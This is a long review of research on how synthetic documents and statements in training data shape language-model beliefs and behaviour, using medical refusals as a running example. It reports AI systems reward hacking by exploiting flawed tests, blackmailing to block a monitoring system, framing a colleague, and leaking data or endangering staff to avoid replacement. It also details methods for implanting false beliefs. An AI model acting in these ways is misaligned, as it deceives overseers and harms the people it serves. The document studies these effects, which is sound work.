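The simplest explanation Meinke and Evans suggest is that the model memorises the statements and recalls them while answering. When a user mentions a swollen knee, the model's early layers would retrieve information linked to the word "knee", such as the fact that it is a joint. That information might include the statement that AI assistants should answer questions about knees. If the system prompt has also described the model as an AI assistant, later layers could combine the two and raise the probability of replying "Sure".

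If a statement changes behaviour by being recalled when the model answers, its effect on a refusal would depend on the prompt. The shift would be larger when the question clearly prompted recall of the statement, and smaller when it avoided the subject's name. The recalled statement would also have to compete with the trained refusal each time. Recall alone is not enough, since small models in the chatbot experiments recited descriptions that they rarely followed.

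Alternatively, the inference could happen during training. The weight updates that help the model predict sentences about knees might also strengthen a direct link between questions about knees and helpful replies, so the model would not have to retrieve the sentence when a user asks. Meinke and Evans leave it to future work to find out which explanation is right. One test would be to train the model on unrelated text until it could no longer recite the statements, then measure the probability of "Sure" again. If the shift remained, the conclusion must have been stored separately, and a developer could not assume that a statement had become harmless just because the model no longer repeated it.

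Imran and colleagues draw a related distinction between multi-step reasoning and association. In multi-step reasoning, a model that sees replies in German first infers the description "answers in German" and then finds the name that goes with it, Pangolin. In association, training has given the name and the description similar internal representations, so activating one partly activates the other. Only multi-step reasoning would let the model work out which chatbot would *not* have written a reply. For a refusal, the two mechanisms would have different effects when statements are worded as "never refuse", because association with the word "refuse" alone could make the model less willing to answer.

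#### A fixed vector

Wang and colleagues found a still simpler mechanism in some fine-tuned models. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as vectors, or long lists of numbers, called activations. Fine-tuning can amount to adding the same vector to these activations, whatever the prompt.

Wang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, for Google's Gemma 3 12B and left the original weights unchanged. In one task, they trained the model to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option, without labels identifying which was which, then tested whether it could identify its own attitude to risk. They recorded what the adapter added to the activations on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The added vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction, or its opposite, in both texts. For the model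 trained to choose safely, the words most closely aligned with that direction included "cautious", "lowering" and equivalents in other languages.

They also trained a single vector from scratch, without an adapter, and it matched or beat the adapter on most of the tasks. Applying this to refusals requires a further inference, because the training data consisted of choices, distances between cities and outputs of mathematical functions, not statements about how an AI behaves.

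If statements about medical advice acted through a fixed vector, they would make the model more willing to answer all medical questions, and perhaps all questions. A statement about knees would increase its willingness to answer questions about elbows just as much as questions about knees. A fixed vector cannot explain the medical result on its own, because the average there cancels any uniform change in willingness, so the 0.58 nats must come from something that differed between items.

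A vector could still be involved if its effect depended on the prompt. In the tasks about cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added the trained vector only at the invented codename, and a similar change could in principle attach to the word "knee". They also trained a model to take risks only when a trigger phrase was present, and found that one vector, added at the same position every time, was enough to produce this conditional behaviour. (In that task, neither the vector nor the adapter let the model report that it had a trigger.)

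Ordinary training data would rarely be as balanced as the data in the medical experiment. If most articles about AI and medicine favour giving advice, nothing would cancel out a general increase in the model's willingness to answer, and a fixed vector could weaken refusals on subjects that no article mentions. No experiment has tested this with refusals.

### Statements that make later training more effective

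A statement might also have little effect by itself but change how the model responds to later training. Imran and colleagues tested this with Axolotl, a chatbot that favours words beginning with vowels. GPT-4o learned the habit in fewer rounds if it had already trained on descriptions of the chatbot. Each round used the 50 longest replies from one band, defined by the share of words that began with vowels. The bands ranged from 30–40% to more than 90%.

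The two models behaved similarly before the first round and differed clearly only from the fourth. To see whether the model had connected the habit with the chatbot described in its training data, Imran and colleagues asked it for its name after every round. It called itself Axolotl more often after the first two rounds, which suggests it had made the connection. The rate then mostly fell, and from the sixth round it was lower than before the vowel training, though the habit had become much stronger. The model may have forgotten the descriptions as it trained on new data, or the faster learning may have had less to do with the name than the researchers thought.

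The comparison also has a weakness, because the control model was not trained on any descriptions and so had less fine-tuning overall. The descriptions were all similar in length and made the model's replies shorter, and Imran and colleagues say they do not know how this affected the results. A control trained on descriptions of an unrelated habit would have been more informative.

If the finding holds for medical advice, a model trained on statements that assistants should discuss symptoms might still refuse at first, but stop refusing sooner once a developer fine-tuned it on replies that came close to giving medical advice. Testing the model before that fine-tuning would not reveal this. This is an inference from one harmless habit in one model.

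### What makes a claim take hold

The statements in the medical experiment were bare, repetitive rules. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied a much more elaborate way of teaching a model a claim. They began with several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim was true, including its background and consequences. They then used another model to turn this description into about 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model already trained as an assistant, on the mixture.

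Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible recent events to obvious violations of basic science. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

#### Consistency, directness and variety

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents mattered by starting with a deliberately poor set. Some documents contradicted the invented world, some supported the claim only vaguely, and some had unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had a model revise one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with each other, or making them support the claim more directly, substantially increased how often the fine-tuned model went along with the claim. Making them look more realistic had a much smaller effect.

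The model also accepted the claims about equally often whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models can learn to rely on definitions written in a style that has proved useful, but Slocum and colleagues changed only the names and credentials in the text. A famous institution's name may have little effect unless the model has had reason to connect it with accurate claims. For refusals, this suggests that an obscure blog post about AI and medicine could influence the model as much as an official-looking one, if both make the same point equally clearly.

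Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from fewer prompts, which made them less varied. The model still repeated the false claim when asked directly, but it became much worse at applying the claim in other contexts. Replying to a patient is one such context, so a large number of near-identical statements could change what a model says about giving medical advice without much affecting whether it gives any.

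#### Quantity and plausibility

Models typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and the least plausible claims needed more. The medical experiment used far less text, probably at most about 24,000 tokens of statements (1,600 sentences of perhaps 15 tokens each). Its effect may have been small partly because the model was trained on so little text about each item, though the two studies used different models and measured different things.

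Claims that the model found more plausible before training were easier to teach. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility as the probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most of their tests, this accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between claims. The easiest claims to teach concerned events after the model's original training data ended, because nothing in that data contradicted them. "Assistants released next year will answer questions about knees" is such a claim, so a model might accept it easily, but would not necessarily apply it to itself.

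Training can also give a model a general habit of accepting claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, on documents about false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in the same place. On simple questions, the original model treated such a fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. The model accepted the facts less readily when a user challenged it, and the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. Because the new facts were in the prompt, the experiment does not show how a model treats new claims that it sees only in training.

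#### How deep the change goes

Slocum and colleagues call a successful result a belief, meaning that the model treats the claim much as it treats facts from its original training. They judged this by whether the model applied the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled that for true statements.

To test the claim about cakes, for instance, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The model usually relied on the false claim, except when the claim was among the most implausible. It also tended to defend the claim through four rounds of debate with another model, and did so even when the prompt warned that its recent training had included something false. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer reasoning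 before the answer made almost no difference.

They also trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. For most claims, the probe classified the taught falsehood as true and the real fact as false. A stricter probe, built to detect false claims taught this way, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones.

Training had a less reliable effect when the claims were obviously false. A model taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Putting a claim in the prompt, without any training, could also change the model's answers, but the effect often disappeared when the model was challenged.

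Belief depth stayed the same or increased with model size, while the trend in the original teacher task was nearly flat. Larger models may therefore be more easily influenced by claims in rich, varied training documents than one would expect from the GPT-3 results.

These were all factual claims. Slocum and colleagues did not study normative claims, such as "AI assistants should answer questions about knees". A model could accept such a claim and still refuse to answer.

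### When an accepted claim does not govern behaviour

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether a claim taught through documents would control what a model learned from later training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Earlier studies had found that models trained to do this can also develop emergent misalignment, in which they behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving users.

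In inoculation prompting, the prompt used during training describes reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but the bad behaviour spreads much less. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents the model had read beforehand could have the same effect, with nothing added to the prompt.

#### The documents and the training

The researchers generated about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour because it helped developers find and fix weaknesses. The documents contained about 200 million tokens in total, ten times as much synthetic text as Slocum and colleagues normally used for a claim. One imitated a *Scientific American* article from 2035, with invented experts and statistics. The researchers then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

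The model then went through reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. It could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and the prompt described both tricks. For comparison, Jose and Stastny trained other models without the documents, with inoculation prompts, or on a version of the problems with no exploitable flaws.

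Before the reinforcement learning, the documents appeared to have worked. The model described reward hacking more favourably, applied the idea in related tasks and held to it in debates. It also gave higher ratings to examples of the hacking replies it would later learn to produce, even when the researchers attributed them to another AI.

#### The effect on misalignment

Jose and Stastny measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Another measured whether the model would use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and the last measured whether it would frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

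The documents did not prevent the misalignment. After learning to hack, models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 (four runs), while models that learned to hack without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36 (five runs). A permutation test gave a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible with so few runs. Inoculation prompts kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never learned to hack.

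Part of the difference was there before the reinforcement learning. The documents alone had raised the score for disrupting the monitoring system from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons that Jose and Stastny could not fully explain. Without that test, the documents made little difference at first, and the gap opened up during training:

| Average misalignment, without the monitoring test | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
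|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Documents approving of reward hacking | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The models with the documents learned to hack sooner, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 training steps. But in both groups, the models that hacked ended up doing it almost 100% of the time, so the models with the documents had not simply done more hacking. Misalignment also stopped rising once the hacking rate levelled off.

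#### New and existing associations

Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association in a model more easily than break an old one. The original training data presumably linked reward hacking with other bad behaviour, and the new documents would have had to undo that link. The new documents may even have strengthened it by mentioning reward hacking and alignment together so often.

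To test this idea, the researchers generated about 19,000 documents in which AI systems that hack their rewards also tend to judge actions by their consequences. The original model did not strongly associate the two, and learning to hack did not noticeably change its ethical reasoning. When it was trained on the documents before learning to hack, it appealed to consequences in its moral justifications much more often. The documents alone had no comparable effect. A third as many documents as before had therefore steered what the model learned from later training, this time in the intended direction.

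The comparison is suggestive, but the two sets of documents differed in other ways. The consequentialism documents predicted that one trait would accompany another, while the inoculating documents were meant to stop a trait from spreading. Jose and Stastny also acknowledge that the inoculating documents added a new association between reward hacking and being helpful.

The content of the documents may also be part of the explanation. The admirable AI in the imitation magazine article finds a loophole and reports it to its developers, but the model in the programming task exploited the loophole to pass the tests, and reporting it was not part of the task. A model could accept that reporting flaws is good without seeing its own hacking as an example of this. The model's higher ratings for actual hacking replies are only partly evidence against this explanation, and Jose and Stastny agree that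 documents about the specific tricks might have worked better. They also tested only one model and one training environment, and they updated the model through a LoRA adapter instead of changing all its weights.

#### What this implies for refusals

An assistant trained to refuse medical questions already associates those questions with refusing. If Jose and Stastny's explanation is right, training documents that favour giving medical advice might change the assistant's stated opinion more easily than its replies to patients. The comparison with reward hacking is loose, because the link between reward hacking and misconduct presumably came from an enormous pretraining corpus, whereas a refusal may rest on a fairly small number of examples and be easier to undo.

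The documents plausibly encouraged hacking, and they did make the model learn to hack sooner. The GPT-4o model that had read about Axolotl also learned the described habit sooner. In the hacking experiment, this may be partly because the documents explained how such exploits work. But if documents in favour of a behaviour generally make it easier to learn, articles in favour of medical advice could leave an assistant's refusals intact and still make them easier for later training to remove.

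To detect either problem reliably, a developer has to ask the assistant about a swollen knee, and ask again after each further round of training. Asking for its views on the refusal policy would not work, because it might agree that AI systems should discuss knee problems and still refuse to, or it might endorse the policy and then abandon it after a little more training.

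## Statements read before the refusal training

Meinke and Evans mixed statements and refusals in one training run, but an ordinary assistant is trained on the statements first. We therefore can't tell from their 0.58-nat result how much of the effect would have remained if the refusals had come last.

The refusal training comes last, which should favour the refusals. But post-training covers only some of the situations an assistant will meet, and in others the model may fall back on what it learned earlier.

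Nobody appears to have measured this with medical refusals. The available evidence concerns other behaviours, and much of it comes from documents written to praise or condemn AI systems.

### Documents about reward hacking

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an early test at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated two sets of documents about Claude, one built on claims such as "Claude will always reward hack when given the chance" and the other on the claim that it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Both sets used hacking and machine learning terms about equally often, so vocabulary alone could not explain a difference in their effects.

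The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with some temptation to cheat. One task was to write a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. The reply counted as reward hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems.

Training on the documents in which Claude hacks raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% (about 0.7 nats), and training on the opposite documents lowered it to 3.5% (about 0.3 nats). In a model from Anthropic's smaller Haiku line, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first kind of training and fell to 2.9% after the second.

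The upward shifts are close to the 0.58 nats in the medical experiment, but they took thousands of times as much text. The documents in which Claude hacks came to about 150 million tokens, and the models were trained on them three times. The two measures also differ, since Hu and colleagues judged whole replies and Meinke and Evans compared opening words. One large model did not hack more after training on the documents that described hacking, and Hu and colleagues could not say why. Many of their criteria were vague enough for a harmless reply to count as a hack.

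The documents had a clearer effect on the models' written reasoning. The share of replies in which the largest model reasoned about maximising its reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on documents in which Claude hacks, and to 2.2% after training on documents in which it never hacks. Some of the latter documents argued that following the user's wishes is the best way to get reward, which apparently made the model reason about reward more often.

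### What post-training removed

Hu and colleagues next tested whether these effects would persist after post-training similar to a real assistant's. They trained some Haiku models with supervised fine-tuning on conversations and others with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies.

Both methods removed the worst effects. With minimal training in how to format answers, the model trained on documents about Claude hacking tried to overwrite the test code in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for a model not trained on them. After realistic post-training, such attempts fell to zero or to within the margin of error. The increase in deception also disappeared, except in one version of the reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning still rose from 0.1% to 1.5%.

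Some milder effects remained. Models trained on the documents in which Claude hacks still hacked slightly more often on everyday tasks, though some of the differences may be noise. The documents in which Claude does not hack still reduced hacking after reinforcement learning, but had no effect after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues think this is because supervised fine-tuning uses replies from an outside source, while reinforcement learning trains the model on its own replies, which may already reflect the documents. They applied the two methods to separate models and expect that using both in sequence, as developers usually do, would remove more of the effect.

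Another test suggests that fine-tuning can hide a tendency without removing it. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models to be helpful, and afterwards even those that had trained on documents about hacking rarely reasoned about reward. They then applied reinforcement learning in a toy environment that rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. All the models began to hack more, but reasoning about reward became much more common in those that had trained on documents that described Claude as hacking. As with the descriptions of Axolotl, tests run before the reinforcement learning would have missed the effect.

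Hu and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might describe at a lab meeting. They also note that training on so many documents at the very end of pretraining made the claims unusually prominent.

### Models trained from scratch

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. From the beginning of training, about 1% of one model's text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well when the stakes were high. Another model's text included the same share of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly. The researchers trained a third model on ordinary text and a fourth on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI.

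The models answered 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Most questions came from articles and similar sources on AI safety. On these, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. The rate was 9% for the model trained with the documents about good behaviour and 51% for the one trained with those about bad behaviour.

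The filtered model chose the misaligned option 31% of the time, a difference of about 0.6 nats from the unfiltered model. This comparison is the most relevant to ordinary assistants because it concerns text that people actually wrote about AI. Statements about AI may not account for the whole difference, since the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and the researchers replaced it by repeating other documents.

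#### Statements or examples?

Like the stories that Kutasov and colleagues used, the synthetic documents were partly examples, not just statements. Tice and colleagues took each question from the articles and generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about AI systems in similar scenarios. A typical document described what the AI chose and why it rejected the alternative.

To check whether the models had only learned the answers to particular questions, the researchers also tested them on 1,503 textbook-based questions for which they had generated no documents. On these questions, the documents about good behaviour also reduced misaligned choices, from 40% to 6%. Those about bad behaviour, when spread throughout training, left the rate at 40%.

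The held-out questions still had the same format and the same sort of dilemma. When Tice and colleagues instead used fiction with kindly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, the results were much worse. The researchers suggest that the main documents may have worked so well because they resembled the test. So the fall from 45% to 9% is weak evidence about what a sentence like "AI assistants should answer questions about knees" would do.

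#### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, which began with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.15 million conversations and continued with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option on the questions from articles, including models that received the synthetic documents only late in training.

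| Documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| None, with most text about AI filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Good behaviour, throughout training | 9% | 9% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Good behaviour, final 1 billion tokens only | 1% | 9% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout training | 51% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
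| Bad behaviour, final 1 billion tokens only | 74% | 43% |

The second column of figures comes from tests with a system prompt that described the model as helpful, honest and harmless. That prompt alone lowered the rates, so the fairest comparisons are between models at the same stage. After post-training, the rate for the model trained throughout on documents about good behaviour was still 25 percentage points lower than the rate for the model trained on none.

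The model trained throughout on documents about bad behaviour ended at 21%, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to undesirable behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. This may not be the whole explanation, because the same model had already become much less misaligned early in midtraining, before any post-training, while still training on the same proportion of bad examples. They have no explanation for this earlier drop.

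Timing mattered. Models given documents about bad behaviour only near the end were at 42% or 43% after post-training, about 0.4 nats above the model given no documents. They received about a tenth as much synthetic text as the model given it throughout.

The safety examples in post-training also mostly dealt with toxic or dangerous user requests, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. A developer who wants a model to refuse medical questions would train it on medical questions, which should remove more of the earlier text's influence. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model for each condition and left out reasoning training, which is now standard at large developers.

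### A larger model with reasoning training

OpenAI used the same collection of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, its small reasoning model from 2025. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AIs that behave well, and another on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and related questions, with no safety training.

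On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on good behaviour was still the most aligned and the one trained on bad behaviour the least, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

Outside those questions, the content of the documents hardly seemed to matter. The two copies trained on documents got similar scores on five of seven chat tests. On the other two, the copy trained on good behaviour did better on a test of blackmail and worse on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as attempting impossible coding tasks without cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

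OpenAI concludes that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. The results also fit a somewhat different explanation, that the documents mainly affect situations similar to those they describe. The gap on the multiple-choice questions remained after reasoning training, and it narrowed as the tests became less similar to the documents.

Both copies trained on documents scored at least as well as the third copy on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment, whether the AIs in it behaved well or badly, may have made the subject more prominent for the model. If the same were true of medicine, articles for and against chatbots giving medical advice might have similar effects on a model. This is speculative, since neither experiment included medical refusals.

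### Documents compared with example replies

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared how well the effects of training on documents and on examples last through later fine-tuning. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, on roughly 2,500 synthetic reports and policy papers that associated concern for animals with good AI systems and good results. They trained another version on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then fine-tuned both versions on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

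They scored the models on 26 questions about animal welfare, with another model as the judge:

| Later fine-tuning | Trained on documents | Trained on example answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 ordinary examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 ordinary examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a much larger effect at first, but most of their advantage was gone after 2,500 ordinary examples. After 5,000, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Forgetting alone doesn't explain why the gap shrank, because ordinary fine-tuning raised the score of the version trained on answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect this has to do with structural differences between their example answers and the ordinary data.

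The version trained on documents also learned from much more relevant text, 5.12 million tokens compared with 0.19 million for the version trained on examples. The examples version learned only from the answers, which were short. The experiment therefore can't show that documents work better than examples when the amounts are equal.

In another experiment, ordinary supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion scores, but reinforcement learning with an AI judge did not. Hu and colleagues had also found that more of an earlier effect remained after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

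Tice and colleagues' models kept much more of what they had learned from documents than Brazilek and Tidmarsh's did. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this is because they trained on documents after instruction tuning, while Tice and colleagues began with untrained models. This could explain the results in the table, but Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran their reinforcement learning experiment on base models, and supervised fine-tuning erased much of the effect there too. The amount of text may matter more, since Tice and colleagues used billions of tokens of documents and Brazilek and Tidmarsh used only a few million.

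### When later training leaves the choice open

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated how much later training a model gets from whether that training settles the question, two factors the other studies had combined. They invented a task in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. In one set of documents, dispatchers followed a charter that shared out the work by fixed rules and ignored price, while in the other they picked the cheapest crews.

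Each model trained on one set of documents, went through ordinary instruction tuning, and then trained on 8,192 examples of the task, in which the charter and the lowest price always led to the same choice. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two conflicted. GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on the other set.

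The documents thus had a very large effect even after two further rounds of training, because neither round gave the model a reason to prefer one rule. (When 2% of the examples contradicted the documents, most of the effect disappeared.)

The effect also depended on the later training method. In another model, the charter documents increased how often the model followed the charter by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of case. Hu and colleagues, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh, found the reverse. One possible reason is that the reinforcement learning in those two studies rewarded general qualities such as helpfulness, while Baines and colleagues rewarded success at the task itself, and the models without charter documents also drifted towards the cheapest crew.

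When the models could reason before answering, they sometimes quoted phrases from the charter but still chose the cheapest crew. As in earlier experiments, recalling a rule was not enough to make the models follow it.

The charter documents contained many worked examples of dispatchers applying the rules. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples covering five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score on the other two clauses from 19% to 53%. To see how much the worked examples mattered, they replaced the ones for those two clauses with descriptions of the same length, and the gain was smaller. Gemma 3 27B gained less in both cases. A general statement about an AI's conduct therefore seems to have less lasting influence than a document that narrates the conduct in detail.

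### How earlier text affects what refusals teach

Earlier text might also strengthen or weaken refusals by changing how the model learns them. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They trained small models on 500 billion tokens of text and inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents. Each comment was written from the point of view of an AI with particular values judging the preceding passage. Some models were trained on these comments throughout pretraining, some only at the end and some at both times. All then had the same post-training, which included examples of how to handle harmful requests.

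Models trained on the comments were harder to trick into fulfilling harmful requests than models trained without them, and late comments worked better than early ones. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the comments strengthened the refusals the models learned next. In moral dilemmas, which test broader values, models that saw the comments from the start made better choices, but late comments alone brought no improvement.

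These comments were unusually similar to demonstrations, because they were in the first person and followed the same marker that later introduced the assistant's replies. The benefits also shrank when the post-training data did not match the character in the comments. Minder and colleagues tested text that supported the refusals, so the idea that opposing text would weaken them is an inference.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to confine what a model learns in later training to one setting. They invented a special mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs behave badly in that mode but normally outside it. They then trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the mode. Finally, they trained it to give reckless medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, with a system prompt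 that placed it in the special mode.

Outside the mode, the model gave reckless advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but no documents. The association had persisted through 200,000 conversations and still affected what the model learned from the advice. But the result did not hold reliably for a smaller and a larger model of the same family, and prompts that resembled the training prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour. Most of the documents also contained sample conversations with commentary, so they were not purely statements.

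The same mechanism could limit where a model refuses. Suppose a model trains on articles that describe medical refusals as a peculiarity of one company's consumer app, and its developer then fine-tunes it to refuse medical questions, using examples whose system prompt names that app. The model might not refuse the same questions in a hospital's product. Nobody has tested this, and refusals taught under many system prompts should be less likely to be limited this way.

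### What this suggests for a question about a knee

The results of Tice and colleagues allow a rough estimate, if a medical refusal would respond like their multiple-choice questions. Suppose an assistant that had never trained on statements in favour of medical advice would answer 1% of questions about swollen knees. After post-training, the unfiltered model was about 0.3 nats more misaligned than the filtered one, and a shift of that size would raise the 1% to 1.3%. The 0.4 nats that remained from documents about bad behaviour seen late in training would raise it to 1.5%. The largest surviving effect, 1.6 nats from documents about good behaviour seen throughout training, would raise it to only 4.7%.

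None of these effects is nearly large enough to override the refusal. Even the largest would do so only if the assistant already answered more than about 17% of such questions. The true effect may well be smaller, because medical refusal training targets the behaviour directly and few web pages are as insistent as the synthetic documents.

The danger is greater when the example refusals fit more than one rule. If they all concerned serious symptoms, they would fit both a rule against all medical advice and a rule against advice on serious conditions. Earlier text in which AI systems help people with minor injuries could then lead the model to adopt the narrower rule. By analogy with the dispatchers, the model might usually give advice on a mildly swollen knee even though it had refused every medical question in its training. This would not strictly be an override, because the developer never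 taught the model to refuse that kind of question, but the developer might not notice the difference between the two rules until a user asked such a question.

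## When statements and demonstrations disagree

Example refusals about ears and wrists don't contradict a statement that assistants should answer questions about knees, but an example refusal about a knee does. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that whether the examples contradict the statement matters more than the amount of text devoted to either.

An idealised calculation helps to explain why. Suppose a learner has to choose between two rules, A and B, and updates its odds after each demonstration as probability theory prescribes. After demonstrations $d_1$ to $d_n$,

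$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(B\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}=\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(d_i\mid A)}{P(d_i\mid B)}.$$

The first term on the right is the learner's preference before it sees any demonstrations, which may come from statements. A demonstration that both rules predict equally well adds zero, so ten thousand of them would leave that preference unchanged. A demonstration that is ten times as likely under rule B as under rule A subtracts 2.3 nats, so two of them would reverse a preference of 50 to 1 for A. Language models learn much less efficiently than this and can adopt a mixture of rules instead of choosing one. But the calculation shows how a few contrary examples could outweigh a large body of text, even when thousands of ambiguous examples do not.

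### Demonstrations that leave the rule open

Li and colleagues tested the ambiguous case with chats about cheese, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could reflect a taste for affordable things, for American things, or only a taste in cheese. Before the chats, they trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to support for America.

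Both copies then trained on identical chats but generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers about economics and culture. Copies that had trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed these values less strongly. Li and colleagues concluded that the documents had an effect of their own and also influenced what the models learned from the chats.

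Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and tested that conclusion more strictly. If $T$ measures how strongly a model shows a value, the documents have changed what the chats teach only if

$$\bigl[T(\text{documents and chats})-T(\text{documents})\bigr]-\bigl[T(\text{chats})-T(\text{neither})\bigr]>0.$$

The first bracket is how much the chats change a model already trained on the documents, and the second is how much they change a model without that training. As an invented example, suppose the chats raised the rate of pro-American answers from 50% to 70% in the first model and from 40% to 45% in the second. The result would be 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points.

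Across six models and two values, the result was clearly positive in six of the twelve tests, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama, the model Li and colleagues had used, showed an effect of 16 points for the documents about America but none for those about affordability. Baines and colleagues ran each test only once and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, which may explain part of the inconsistency. Even so, the cheese result seems to depend heavily on the model and the value.

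The dispatcher task produced a much larger effect. GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents and then on ambiguous examples, compared with only 37% when unrelated text replaced the documents. After the documents alone, it followed the charter only 33% of the time, and about a quarter of its replies gave no usable answer. The examples taught it to do the task, and the documents largely determined which rule it used.

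This effect was much weaker after reinforcement learning. Models that answered without written reasoning all ended up mildly preferring the cheapest crew, whichever documents they had trained on. With written reasoning, the charter documents gave a moderate advantage, which reinforcement learning slightly reduced.

#### Harmful actions by AI agents

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a more serious behaviour. An AI agent handling a company's email discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

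The researchers wrote a behaviour specification that covered such situations. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Alibaba models on documents about this specification, then on demonstrations in which the assistant answered a single question in line with it. The demonstrations were ordinary conversations, so the email task was new to the models. The rates of harmful actions were as follows:

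| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

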